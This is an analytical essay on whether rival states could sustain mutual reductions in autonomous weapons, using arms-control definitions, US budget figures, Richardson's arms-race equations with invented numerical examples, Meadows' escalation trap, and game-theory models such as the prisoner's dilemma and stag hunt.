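# Mutual disarmament during an arms race in autonomous weapons

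## The race in autonomous weapons and what a reduction would mean

In mutual disarmament, rival states give up weapons on the condition, written or unwritten, that the others do the same. States have tried it with warships, poison gas and nuclear missiles. For more than a decade, diplomats, military officers and researchers have discussed limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. Meanwhile, rival powers are investing in the technology, and any that stops has reason to fear that the others will continue.

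### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the definition includes weapons an operator can watch and override, as long as they need no further input to attack. A person still decides to send the weapon out but may not know which target it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish news channel Anews explained in November 2026. A remotely piloted drone may look the same from the ground, but a person at a screen chooses its target and decides to fire.

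A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to qualify as autonomous. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Autonomous weapons appeal to militaries partly because an enemy can jam the link between a piloted drone and its pilot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes operations under such conditions as the expected use of lethal autonomous weapons, but adds that these weapons are "not yet in widespread development".

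Many designs fall between the piloted drone and the fully autonomous one. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of underwater vehicles. According to the later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. In the version that other researchers usually reproduce, the human does everything at level 1. Over the next three levels, the computer offers options, narrows them down and finally recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to object and then acts. From level 7, it acts first and reports afterwards, and the requirement to report weakens until, at level 10, the computer ignores the human altogether.

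For arms control, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. A level 5 weapon attacks only if an operator approves, while a level 6 weapon attacks unless an operator intervenes, even if the operator is distracted, dead or cut off by jamming. In *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, a simulation study from the Dutch research institute TNO, Wilmes and van Waas (2024) set their cap on autonomy at level 5. A cap on autonomy is an agreed limit on what a weapon may do without human approval, not on the number of weapons. They regard level 5 as generally consistent with "meaningful human control", a phrase common in the diplomatic debate. The Pentagon's categories divide at about the same place. It calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it attacks only what an operator has selected, and autonomous if an operator merely supervises it.

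In practice, the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is blurred. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation whose tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the approval still covers each tank that the swarm then hunts down. The same machine can also fall on either side of the line. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final call on each attack. A mixture of design and operating procedure keeps the Altius at level 5, and a rival would have trouble observing either. No general legal rule requires this practice. Horowitz (2025),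 in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy doesn't require a human "in the loop", although officials often say it does.

### The terms of the debate

Research on arms races and arms control uses specialized terms. The examples in the table are simplified, and all but the first are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | A build-up in which each rival arms in response to the other's arms | Before 1914 Britain and Germany each built battleships partly because the other did. |
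| Security dilemma | The situation in which what one state does to be safe makes its rival less safe | A state automates its air defences, and its neighbour, now less able to deter it, automates its attack drones. |
| Reduction | A cut in the number or capability of weapons a state holds; disarmament is a reduction that is deep or complete | A state scraps half of its attack drones. |
| Stable reduction | A reduction that neither side gains by reversing and that small shocks or suspicions do not undo | Two states have halved their stocks, and when a false report of cheating appears they send inspectors and stay at half. |
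| Crisis stability | The absence of an incentive to strike first when war seems near | Two states disperse their drones so widely that neither could destroy the other's in a surprise attack. |
| Breakout | A rapid return to forbidden weapons or capabilities before the rival can respond | A state installs new software overnight, and thousands of its drones no longer wait for approval. |
| Substitution | The shift of competition from what an agreement limits to what it leaves free | Two states limit armed aircraft and spend the savings on armed boats. |

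A proposal to "reduce autonomous weapons" can mean at least four things. The most familiar is a cut in numbers. Numerical limits made sense for battleships, which took years to build and which nobody could hide. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that a Pentagon programme that began in December 2025 aims to buy about 340,000 small drones in two years for $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 each. A state that scrapped such drones could replace them quickly, so even under a low numerical limit it could soon break out of the agreement.

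States could instead limit the degree of autonomy, such as with a cap at level 5, without limiting the number of weapons. This would address the feature that causes the alarm while letting each side keep its drones. The weakness, as the Altius illustrates, is that a permitted weapon may already have the forbidden capability.

A limit on permitted uses would allow autonomous weapons for some tasks and forbid them for others, while leaving the hardware in the arsenal. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive, since replaced, had a rule of this type. It let human-supervised autonomous weapons select targets to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but excluded humans as targets. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, with restrictions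 on the rest.

The remaining option, restricting spending or development, would take effect earliest, before a weapon exists. It would also be the first to meet the problem of civilian industry, because private firms do much of the relevant research for commercial reasons, and a government that froze its military budget for autonomy could still use their results later. Each of the four limits encourages states to shift their efforts to areas covered by the other three. A ceiling on numbers, for instance, rewards the state that makes each machine more capable.

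### Whether the competition is an arms race

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) disputes that a race exists, using a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace set out in 1979. Under that test, an arms race needs two or more states of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not domestic causes. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25. In Scharre's view, the United States and China arguably met the conditions of comparable strength and interdependent policy, but did not meet the condition on spending growth. An independent estimate put US military research spending on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. *AI and International Stability* (2021),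 published by CNAS, the Washington think tank where Scharre works, likened the trend to the earlier military adoption of computers.

The argument has a gap because Wallace's test is about growth, and a 0.7 per cent share doesn't show how fast spending is growing. Even a small budget line can double every year. The figure does show that AI in 2020 was far too small an item to push total military spending up at the speed of a race.

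Scharre called the competition a security dilemma and saw two main dangers in it. One was that each side would automate to match the other's speed until people could no longer control the fighting. The other was that militaries afraid of falling behind would cut corners on testing. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case is good evidence of how haste affects testing, but it is much weaker evidence of how much haste a rivalry creates, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival.

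The Pentagon has since asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, a rise of 42 per cent according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that coordinates work on autonomous systems and had received $225.9 million the year before. Part of that increase is bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure consolidates "all unmanned efforts" across the department. ExecutiveGov's breakdown assigns $16.9 billion of the $54 billion to buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defence against drones, $13.5 billion to logistics and only $4.5 billion to "collaborative autonomy". The budget lines do not show how many of the machines would choose their own targets.

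The administration's request also needs approval from Congress. DefenseScoop (2026) and others reported that the administration wanted $350 billion of the total to go through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. By November 2026 Congress had not advanced that package, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* instead sets out a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* counts $3 billion of that for the autonomous warfare group, about thirteen times the group's previous budget. But the overall budget would grow far less. If $1.5 trillion is a rise of 42 per cent, the current budget is about $1.06 trillion, and the Senate's bill would add roughly 4 per cent before inflation, though the two totals may not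 cover exactly the same accounts. By Wallace's test, US defense spending would grow at the pace of an arms race under the administration's request and at a normal pace under the Senate's bill.

Scharre's claim about money now looks weak for autonomous weapons as a category, but his wider claim is harder to dismiss. We cannot tell from American figures alone whether Chinese or Russian spending is growing at the same rate, or whether rivalry is the cause. The evidence from deployment is also inconclusive. Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but that estimate does not separate piloted drones from autonomous ones. Scharre's warning about testing looks more pressing than it did. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants to go from thousands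 of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions, and has told officials to find regulations that slow adoption. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work by October 2027 if Congress authorises it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. These plans do not prove that anyone has skipped a test, but they create the kind of schedule under which the Osprey's testers did.

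Other definitions set no threshold for growth. Wilmes and van Waas take three conditions from an earlier modeller, Caspary: a state must feel militarily insecure, its arming must burden its economy, and it must hold grievances against its rival. A looser definition, in which each side arms because the other does, is enough for the question of mutual reduction. A reduction is hard to maintain because rivals respond to each other, whether their budgets grow by 4 per cent or by 40.

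### The case for mutual reduction and the case against

One argument for mutual reduction is that if each side's new autonomous weapons merely offset the other's, both have spent money without becoming safer, and a matched cut would preserve the balance for less money. Another is that competition over speed may lead each side to give up control it would rather have kept. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how his country would respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Scharre compares this with financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes and regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast. States have no such regulator and would have to agree on a halt themselves. Reduction could also lower the risk of accidents. A human patrol can follow an order to defend a disputed border without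 starting a war, but the CNAS paper argues that an autonomous patrol follows its programming even when the rules no longer fit the situation. If these arguments are right, rivals share an interest in restraint that could sustain a reduction.

Critics of a reduction argue that this shared interest is too weak to sustain one. Much of autonomy is software, which a state can change in secret, and governments do not yet agree on what the term covers. Talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 with a mandate for two more years of work and no decision on binding rules. A state that keeps humans in control may lose the next war if its rival secretly stops doing so, and Wilmes and van Waas report a risk of this kind for the leading power in their simulation. CNAS notes that in the past restraint frequently collapsed once fighting began, even where both sides had wanted it. Some theorists also doubt that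 restraint is always the wiser policy. Charles Glaser, whom Scharre cites, argues that a state can be right to compete even when it knows that its rival will arm in reply. Scharre advised the United States to stay in the competition and make it safer through better testing and exchanges of information. On this view, such measures would remove much of the danger, while a deep reduction would add risks that inspectors could not rule out.

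No treaty yet limits autonomous weapons specifically, so the evidence on these claims is indirect. Feedback models, such as the systems scientist Donella Meadows' account of escalation, show where a race leads if each side responds in an assumed way, but not whether real governments respond that way. Game theory identifies the conditions under which two rivals will keep a bargain that each is tempted to break, but researchers have to supply the gains and losses. Computer simulations let researchers vary many assumptions at once and see which ones matter, within the limits of their equations. Experiments record actual choices by people or by language models (the AI systems behind chatbots), though without the stakes that real countries face. Statistical studies cover many real rivalries but have trouble separating causes from coincidences. Rivals have sometimes cut their arsenals in the middle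 of a race, though most of those cuts involved weapons that were easier to count than software. Technical work on verification, the means by which each side checks that the other complies, bears directly on whether anyone could detect a breach of a cap on autonomy. What governments have done about autonomous weapons so far is the best guide to what they would accept today, but it is poor evidence of what they might accept after a disaster.

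## Feedback models: Meadows' escalation trap and Richardson's equations

Feedback models treat an arms race as two quantities that push each other up or down. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, wrote this process as a pair of equations. Donella Meadows later described the same process in words and proposed two ways out. Her proposals depend on certain conditions, and Richardson's equations help to work out how demanding those conditions are.

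### Meadows' escalation trap

*System Traps . . . and Opportunities*, a chapter of Meadows' *Thinking in Systems* (2008), compares an arms race to a children's fight in which each child hits back a little harder. Meadows traces the escalation to how each side sets its goal. A state in an arms race wants slightly more weapons than its rival appears to have, so its goal moves whenever the rival builds. When both sides follow this rule, they create a reinforcing loop, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. A thermostat, by contrast, has a fixed goal, such as 18°C, and stops the heating when the room reaches it.

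Suppose two states have 100 drones each and both want 10 per cent more than the other. Each builds up to 110, sees that the other has done the same, and builds up to 121. After ten rounds each has about 259 drones and neither has gained on the other. Meadows says that such growth is exponential and can reach extremes surprisingly fast. That is true if each side wants a percentage lead. If each wanted a fixed lead of ten drones, each side's total would rise by ten every round.

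In the escalation trap, each side responds to the arms it believes the other has. According to Meadows, the United States and the Soviet Union exaggerated their reports of each other's arms for years to justify building more. An exaggerated report drives escalation just as a real build-up does. Autonomous weapons are easy to exaggerate because a rival can count drones more easily than it can tell which ones require human approval.

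If nothing breaks the loop, Meadows expects one or both competitors to collapse. One way out is unilateral disarmament, in which a state cuts its own arms so that its rival's goal falls. In the drone example, a state that cut to 50 drones and stayed there would lower its rival's goal to 55. Meadows admits that this is "almost unthinkable" within the logic of the race, but she thinks it can work if the state acts with determination and can survive its rival's short-term advantage.

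The other way out is to negotiate a disarmament agreement. Meadows regards this as a change in the structure of the system because it adds balancing loops, feedbacks that push a quantity back towards a target or limit. Parents provide such a loop when they step in as a fight gets rough. An arms agreement could provide one through inspections, if a breach reliably brought a response. Meadows warns that such agreements are hard to get and never very pleasing to the parties, but considers them much better than staying in the race.

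The chapter gives no example of an arms race that ended in either way, so historical evidence is needed to tell whether rivals follow a unilateral cut. Meadows (1986) acknowledged the lack of evidence in a December column, two months after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had discussed deep nuclear cuts at Reykjavik. Opponents of disarmament said that the Soviets always cheated and that nobody could detect it. Supporters replied that the two powers had nearly equal records of keeping and breaking treaties, and that detection was technically possible. Meadows thought both positions rested on interpretation and faith, and that both were self-fulfilling. She preferred disarmament because it would let the United States scale down gradually and test Soviet sincerity at every step, whereas deterrence offered only more weapons and more distrust.

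### Richardson's equations

Richardson's model describes how fast each side's arms level changes:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The arms levels of the two states are x and y, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, explains the other terms.

| Symbols | Meaning | Effect on a state's arms |
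|---|---|---|
| k and l | How strongly each state reacts to the other's arms; Richardson's "defense coefficients" | Push them up, and more so if the rival has more |
| α and β | The fatigue and expense of keeping up one's own arms | Push them down, and more so if the state already has many |
| g and h | Grievance against the other side if positive, contentment if negative | Push them up or down by a fixed amount, whatever either side has |

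The variables in Richardson's equations can stand for budgets, warships or a quality such as missile accuracy. Wilmes and van Waas built their simulation of a race in autonomy on these equations.

The two states are in equilibrium when neither arms level is changing. This happens at

x₀ = (βg + kh) / (αβ − kl) and y₀ = (lg + αh) / (αβ − kl).

The equilibrium is stable if αβ is greater than kl, meaning that both sides return to it after a small disturbance. Suppose one state gains an extra weapon. If nothing else changed, its rival would eventually settle k/α weapons higher, and that increase would lead the first state to want l/β × k/α more. When αβ is greater than kl, this product is below 1, so each response is smaller than the one before and the disturbance dies out. The responses grow if the product is above 1.

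Meadows' trap is an unstable case of Richardson's equations. A state that always builds towards 110 per cent of its rival's level has a k that is 1.1 times its α. If both states do this, kl is 1.21 times αβ, and the race escalates without limit, however slowly they build. Richardson also considered states that react only to the gap between the two arsenals. He rejected those equations as inadequate because they are always stable, whereas arms races do occur. The comparison suggests that a race can level off if both states would be content with parity, but not if both insist on a lead, unless the cost of arming restrains them enough.

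Richardson's claim that "mutual disarmament without satisfaction is not permanent" follows from the equations. If both states disarm completely, x and y are zero, and so are the terms for fear and cost, which leaves dx/dt = g and dy/dt = h. If both sides still have grievances, g and h are positive and both states begin to rearm. Mutual disarmament lasts by itself only if the grievances have gone too. If only one state disarms, fear of its armed rival makes it rearm in the model even if it has no grievance.

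### Illustration: a race that settles

The numbers in this example are invented. Two identical states have k = l = 0.5, α = β = 1 and g = h = 10, with time in years and arms in any unit. Because αβ = 1 exceeds kl = 0.25, the equilibrium is stable. At equilibrium, each state has (10 + 5) / 0.75 = 20 units of arms.

Suppose both states cut their arms to 5 and nothing else changes. For each state, fear of the other adds 2.5 a year, cost subtracts 5 and grievance adds 10, so its arms at first grow by 7.5 a year. They reach about 11 after one year and nearly 19 after five. The agreement fails because it removes weapons without removing the states' reasons for having them.

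If one state cuts to 5 and stays there, the other settles where 0.5 × 5 − y + 10 = 0, which is 12.5. The unilateral cut induces a reduction, as Meadows said it could, and the rival gives up more than a third of its arms. But the rival keeps two and a half times as many weapons for as long as the first state holds back, so its advantage is not short-term. Even if the first state gave up all its weapons, the other would keep 10, because its grievance alone sustains that level.

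In this example, a cut to 5 would last only if at least one of the constants changed. If the states settled most of their dispute and each grievance fell to 2.5, the equilibrium would be 5. Higher costs would also help, since doubling α and β lowers the equilibrium from 20 to about 6.7.

### Illustration: a race with a tipping point

In this second invented example, k = l = 1.5, α = β = 1 and g = h = −10. Each state is content with the other and would have no arms if the other had none, but each reacts strongly to whatever the other has. The equilibrium is again 20 each, but kl is 2.25 and αβ is only 1, so it is unstable. The two equations add up to

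d(x + y)/dt = 0.5(x + y) − 20.

If the two arsenals total more than 40, the total grows ever faster, and if they total less, it shrinks until both states have disarmed. The table starts with 25 on each side, a total of 50, so both states are still arming.

| What one state does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Cuts to 10, then reacts as before | It rearms to about 15 within a year while its rival falls to about 17. Both then decline, and they reach zero after about four years. |
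| Cuts to 17, then reacts as before | Its rival falls to about 22 in the first year. Both then rise, and they pass 25 after a little more than three years. |
| Cuts to 17 and stays there | Its rival falls towards 15.5. After about three months the total drops below 40, and both would keep falling even if the first state went back to its old reactions. |

Meadows' first condition, determination, can decide whether a cut succeeds. A cut to 17 fails if the state goes back to matching its rival straight away, but works if it waits three months. A cut to 10 is deep enough to work without the wait. Her second condition is that the state survives its rival's short-term advantage. After a cut to 10, the rival initially has two and a half times as many weapons, the same ratio as in the race that settles, but in this race the gap almost closes within a year.

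The failed cut to 17 also exposes a weakness in testing a rival's sincerity step by step. The rival reduces its arms in the first year while both sides are still on course for a race, so an observer would probably conclude, wrongly, that the policy was working. A state that took small steps would have to hold each one long enough to see whether its rival's reduction continued. An observer could also wrongly conclude from a resumed race that the rival was insincere, even though its intentions are equally peaceful in every row of the table.

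A state can also change how strongly it reacts, without suddenly cutting its arms. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, assumed that the motives behind an arms race were common to mankind but allowed the constants to differ between nations. Suppose one of the two states lowers its reaction from 1.5 to 0.5 while the other stays at 1.5. The product of the two reactions falls to 0.75, which is less than αβ, and both states eventually disarm. The state that lowered its reaction sees its arms fall first, so it too is temporarily at a disadvantage.

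### Whether an agreement changes the constants

A negotiated cut avoids the problem of one side going first, but the same equations determine whether the cut lasts. In the example with a tipping point, a joint cut from 25 to 21 fails, while one to 19 succeeds. In the example where the race settles, no joint cut lasts without some other change. Meadows' condition that an agreement must add balancing loops therefore matters more than the size of the cut.

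Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, doubted that treaties met this condition. He argued that they did not change the rewards that drove the race, so each side had to trust the other to act against its own short-run benefit. He thought this trust was absent between the superpowers and very hard to create. He proposed a tax on new weapons, equal to the difference between the price of building them and the damage their use could do. In Richardson's terms, the tax would raise α and β. States would still have to agree on who collected it, and Costanza thought the obstacles to a world government might be insurmountable.

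Costanza's objection applies to a treaty that sets only a numerical ceiling. Inspections may reduce k and l, because a state that can see its rival's arsenal has less reason to arm against the worst case. A penalty for violations acts much like a cost. Costanza is right that signing a treaty does not by itself bring about either, which is a reason to judge a proposed limit on autonomous weapons by its enforcement as well as its ceiling.

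### Goodwill, offensive advantage and delay

Wilmes and van Waas took their conditions for an arms race from the modeller William Caspary. In a 1967 critique, Caspary questioned Richardson's use of negative grievance terms and treatment of offensive advantage, both of which matter for disarmament.

A negative grievance reduces a state's arms by the same amount whether it has 25 weapons or none. Once both states reach zero, the equations would therefore give them negative numbers of weapons, which is impossible. Richardson resolved this by treating x and y as threats minus cooperation, measuring threats by military budgets and cooperation by exports to the other side. A negative value then means that trade outweighs arms. But the model no longer measures weapons alone, so a state could "disarm" by exporting more while keeping every weapon.

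The hopeful result in the tipping-point example depends on these negative terms. With grievances of +10 and the same strong reactions, the race would escalate without limit from any starting point, even zero, and a unilateral cut would stop it only if the state made it permanent. Whether a deep cut can reverse a race thus depends partly on whether the rivals are frightened or hostile. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions was defensiveness. If he was right, the prospects for reduction are better than they look, but the constants are hard to measure. According to the lecture notes, even the signs of g and h are hard to determine.

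A cut is harder to sustain when attackers have the advantage. If the side that attacks can beat an equal force, parity no longer makes either side safe, and both want a lead. This would raise k and l in the equations, but the model represents each arsenal by a single number, with no term for what the weapons can do. It treats a drone that can only defend a ship the same as one that can destroy an airfield. It therefore cannot show how removing mainly offensive weapons might calm both sides more than a larger cut across the board.

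Delays bring a different danger. States take time to gather intelligence, debate budgets and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied a version in which each state responds to both arsenals as they were some time ago. Even if αβ is greater than kl, the equilibrium is stable only below a critical delay:

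τ = π / (4(αβ − kl)) × [(α + β) − √((α + β)² − 4(αβ − kl))]

For the race that settles at 20, the formula gives a threshold delay of about 1.05 years. With a longer delay, small differences between the arsenals grow into swings in which one side's arsenal is large while the other's is small. An earlier paper by W. W. Hill wrongly put the threshold three times as high, at about 3.1 years in this example.

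Faria and Martynyuk claim more than their mathematics supports when they conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides desire it. Their equations delay a state's response to its own costs as well as to its rival's arms. If only the response to the rival's arms is delayed, the equilibrium stays stable for any delay so long as αβ exceeds kl, because the restraint from costs always outweighs the late reaction. In their model, crossing the threshold can lead to a lasting cycle of build-up and détente, which is milder than war, or to uncontrolled escalation, depending on how hostility changes as arsenals grow. They derive these possibilities mathematically and do not estimate the delay for any pair of states.

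Late information can still do harm if it makes states overreact. In The Systems Thinker's *Escalation*, the management writer Daniel Kim describes a company that is slow to notice it is falling behind a competitor. By the time it notices, the gap is wide, and it responds in alarm. The competitor takes the sudden response as an attempt to raise the stakes and exaggerates the threat in turn. Kim's example is hypothetical and concerns sales promotions, but a state could learn of a rival's new software just as abruptly. In Richardson's terms, the surprise would raise k, which can destabilise a race even where delay alone would not.

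### How well the equations fit real arms races

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. He plotted the annual increase in the total against the total. The model predicts a straight line if the two sides have the same constants, and his four points lay very close to one. Its slope, k − α, was about 0.73 a year, so each side's reaction to the other outweighed the restraining effect of cost, and the equilibrium was unstable.

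The line crossed zero at about £195 million. Richardson interpreted this as the amount of defence spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. Taken literally, this means that the alliances' combined spending in 1909 was only 2 per cent above a tipping point, and that a joint cut of a little more than £4 million would have reversed the arms race.

Four data points are too few to support so broad a conclusion. Adding the budgets together also hides who was reacting to whom. Germany's budget fell slightly in 1910 while those of France and Russia rose, and the total would look much the same if each government had simply followed its own plans. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, calls this an identification problem, since exponential growth can come from a reaction to a rival, a military-industrial complex at home or a shared response to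 a third country. Some scholars reject the action-reaction model altogether. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, who held that states arm mainly for internal reasons. If this also holds for autonomous weapons, one state's cuts will have little effect on how much its rival arms.

Smith reports that most surveys of the research find limited evidence of stable Richardson equations in military spending over time. Military spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship appears to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The results also depend heavily on how researchers measure spending and which other factors they include, so a researcher with enough freedom over these choices can keep searching until the equations fit.

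*A critique of the Richardson equations*, by Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, tested the model on a single conflict, the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1998 to 2000. They scored each side's reported actions for hostility and added up the scores over time. If the model were right, a side's accumulated hostility should have helped predict its own later escalation, but it did not. Escalation came in peaks that matched major campaigns, and the rainy season interrupted them. This is weak evidence against the arms-race version of the model, as Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge, because they measured hostility, mostly around a shooting war, and Richardson designed the equations for armaments.

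They also proposed a variant in which each state reacts to changes in its rival's behaviour, whatever the current level. If each state responds to an escalation with a smaller one, both return to their normal levels. This variant offers more hope for unilateral restraint, since a calm state can compensate for an aggressive one. But it gives no reason to expect a deep cut to last, because each side drifts back to its normal level once the changes stop.

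The two-state form may also be too simple for autonomous weapons, since more than two powers are interested in them. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even though every pair of them would be stable alone. For example, the race that settles at 20 becomes unstable if a third identical state joins. When all three have equal arms, each state's fear of its two rivals exactly cancels the restraining effect of cost, and grievance adds 10 a year to every arsenal indefinitely. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore fail because of a third country, even if both kept to it.

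### What happens when governments stop to think

Richardson said that his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, lists the absence of choices as the basic gap in such models. The gap is serious for disarmament because a state that disarms during a race does so deliberately. In the illustrations, a side that holds its arms at 5 or 17 is no longer following its own equation. The equations give the rival's response, but they cannot explain why a government would accept the risk or keep to its decision, which are the choices game theory starts from.

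The equations also contain no decision to go to war. Smith therefore distinguishes the stability of an arms race, meaning that arms levels return to an equilibrium, from strategic stability. In the tipping-point example, the state that cuts to 10 faces a rival with 25 when it is weakest. In the equations the rival disarms in response, but a real rival might attack.

Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito took this possibility further and argued that some disarming races can lead to war, while some arms races can lead to peace. *Arms Races and War Initiation* criticises their model for relying on questionable assumptions about when states would launch or deter a nuclear attack. Most of the alternatives it develops suggest that arms races are unlikely to produce a stable peace, although its abstract calls the issue of disarmament "more complicated". The dispute concerns nuclear weapons, but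 it shows that a reduction is not necessarily safe just because both arsenals shrink. Safety also depends on how the cuts are made, and a joint cut has the advantage that neither side has to go through a period of marked inferiority.

### When knowledge counts for more than factories

Cost was the main limit in both illustrations, the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Another version of the model deals with arms races in which social, human and intellectual capital (broadly, skill, knowledge and organisation) matter more than physical capital. The economic limit is weaker in these races, and a stable equilibrium is unlikely.

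Richardson's simpler equations suggest how this could happen. In the race that settles, α and β are 1 and the equilibrium is 20. If weapons became easier to acquire and both constants fell to 0.6, the equilibrium would rise to 100. If they fell to 0.4, there would be no stable equilibrium, even though neither state had become more fearful or more aggrieved.

Autonomy is a plausible case of this kind. Training people and writing software that can choose targets may be slow and expensive, but a state can copy the finished software to another thousand drones for very little. Removing the need for human approval may even save money, since it takes fewer operators. Cost would then give states little reason to stay within a cap on autonomy, so the restraint would have to come from the agreement itself. Cost would still give them some reason to stay within a limit on the number of machines, because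 the software needs machines to carry it, and the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 put far more into buying those machines than into "collaborative autonomy".

Brito and Intriligator (1999), in *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a similar starting point. They argued that software, electronics and information bring increasing returns to scale, meaning that output grows faster than the resources used. Their model can have several stable equilibria, and both sides are better off at a lower one. An arms control agreement could move them from a high equilibrium to a low one, where a small disturbance would give them no reason to climb back. But Smith argues that increasing returns favour the dominant power in a technology, which gives weaker powers a reason to substitute other weapons.

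The two views call for different kinds of agreement. If a low equilibrium exists, the hard part is making a joint cut deep enough to reach it, and enforcement can be lighter afterwards. If no stable equilibrium exists, the parties must keep restraining themselves for as long as the agreement lasts, and any lapse in enforcement can restart the race. Nobody can yet say which view fits autonomous weapons, because that depends on how strongly states react to each other's software and how much hardware still limits them. A government that wrongly assumed a low equilibrium exists would relax its inspections while it still needed them.

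## Game theory: when two rivals can keep a reduction

In game theory, unlike in Richardson's equations, each government picks the policy that serves it best, knowing that its rival is doing the same. A reduction lasts only if both governments would still choose it after working out what they could gain by cheating.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two states must each decide whether to arm or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both arm, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters.

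This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by arming, whether it expects its rival to hold back (5 rather than 3) or to arm (1 rather than 0). Both therefore arm and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 memorandum in which British officers reasoned in much this way about a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. If only Britain built a railway, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would lose only the money it had spent. The officers therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that they never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Had they considered it, they might have decided that a lone British railway was not worth the cost, and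 the game would no longer have been a prisoner's dilemma.

It would have been closer to a stag hunt, a game that comes from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others goes after the rabbit. The arms example becomes a stag hunt if the payoff for arming alone drops from 5 to 2. A state that is sure its rival will hold back then prefers to hold back too, because it gets 3 rather than 2, but a state that expects its rival to arm still arms.

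Whether a state does better by holding back depends on how likely its rival is to do the same. If that probability is p, restraint has an average payoff of 3p and arming has an average payoff of 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. If holding back alone would lead to occupation by the rival, with a payoff of −8 instead of 0, the state would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will hold back.

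Jervis thought this fear of being exploited did more than anything else to drive the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before it responds. After the Napoleonic Wars, for example, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself because it was an island. Austria had strong neighbours and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in their affairs.

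| Game | Outcomes for each state, best to worst | Effect on a reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Arming alone, joint restraint, joint arming, restraint alone | Each side gains by cheating unless it expects a punishment |
| Stag hunt | Joint restraint, arming alone, joint arming, restraint alone | Neither side gains by cheating if it trusts the other |
| Chicken | Arming alone, joint restraint, restraint alone, joint arming | Each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down |

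Even in a stag hunt, rivals can stop trusting each other. Jervis notes that leaders who are content with the present situation cannot bind their successors, who may want something else. A reduction that depends on the goodwill of two particular governments is therefore not yet stable.

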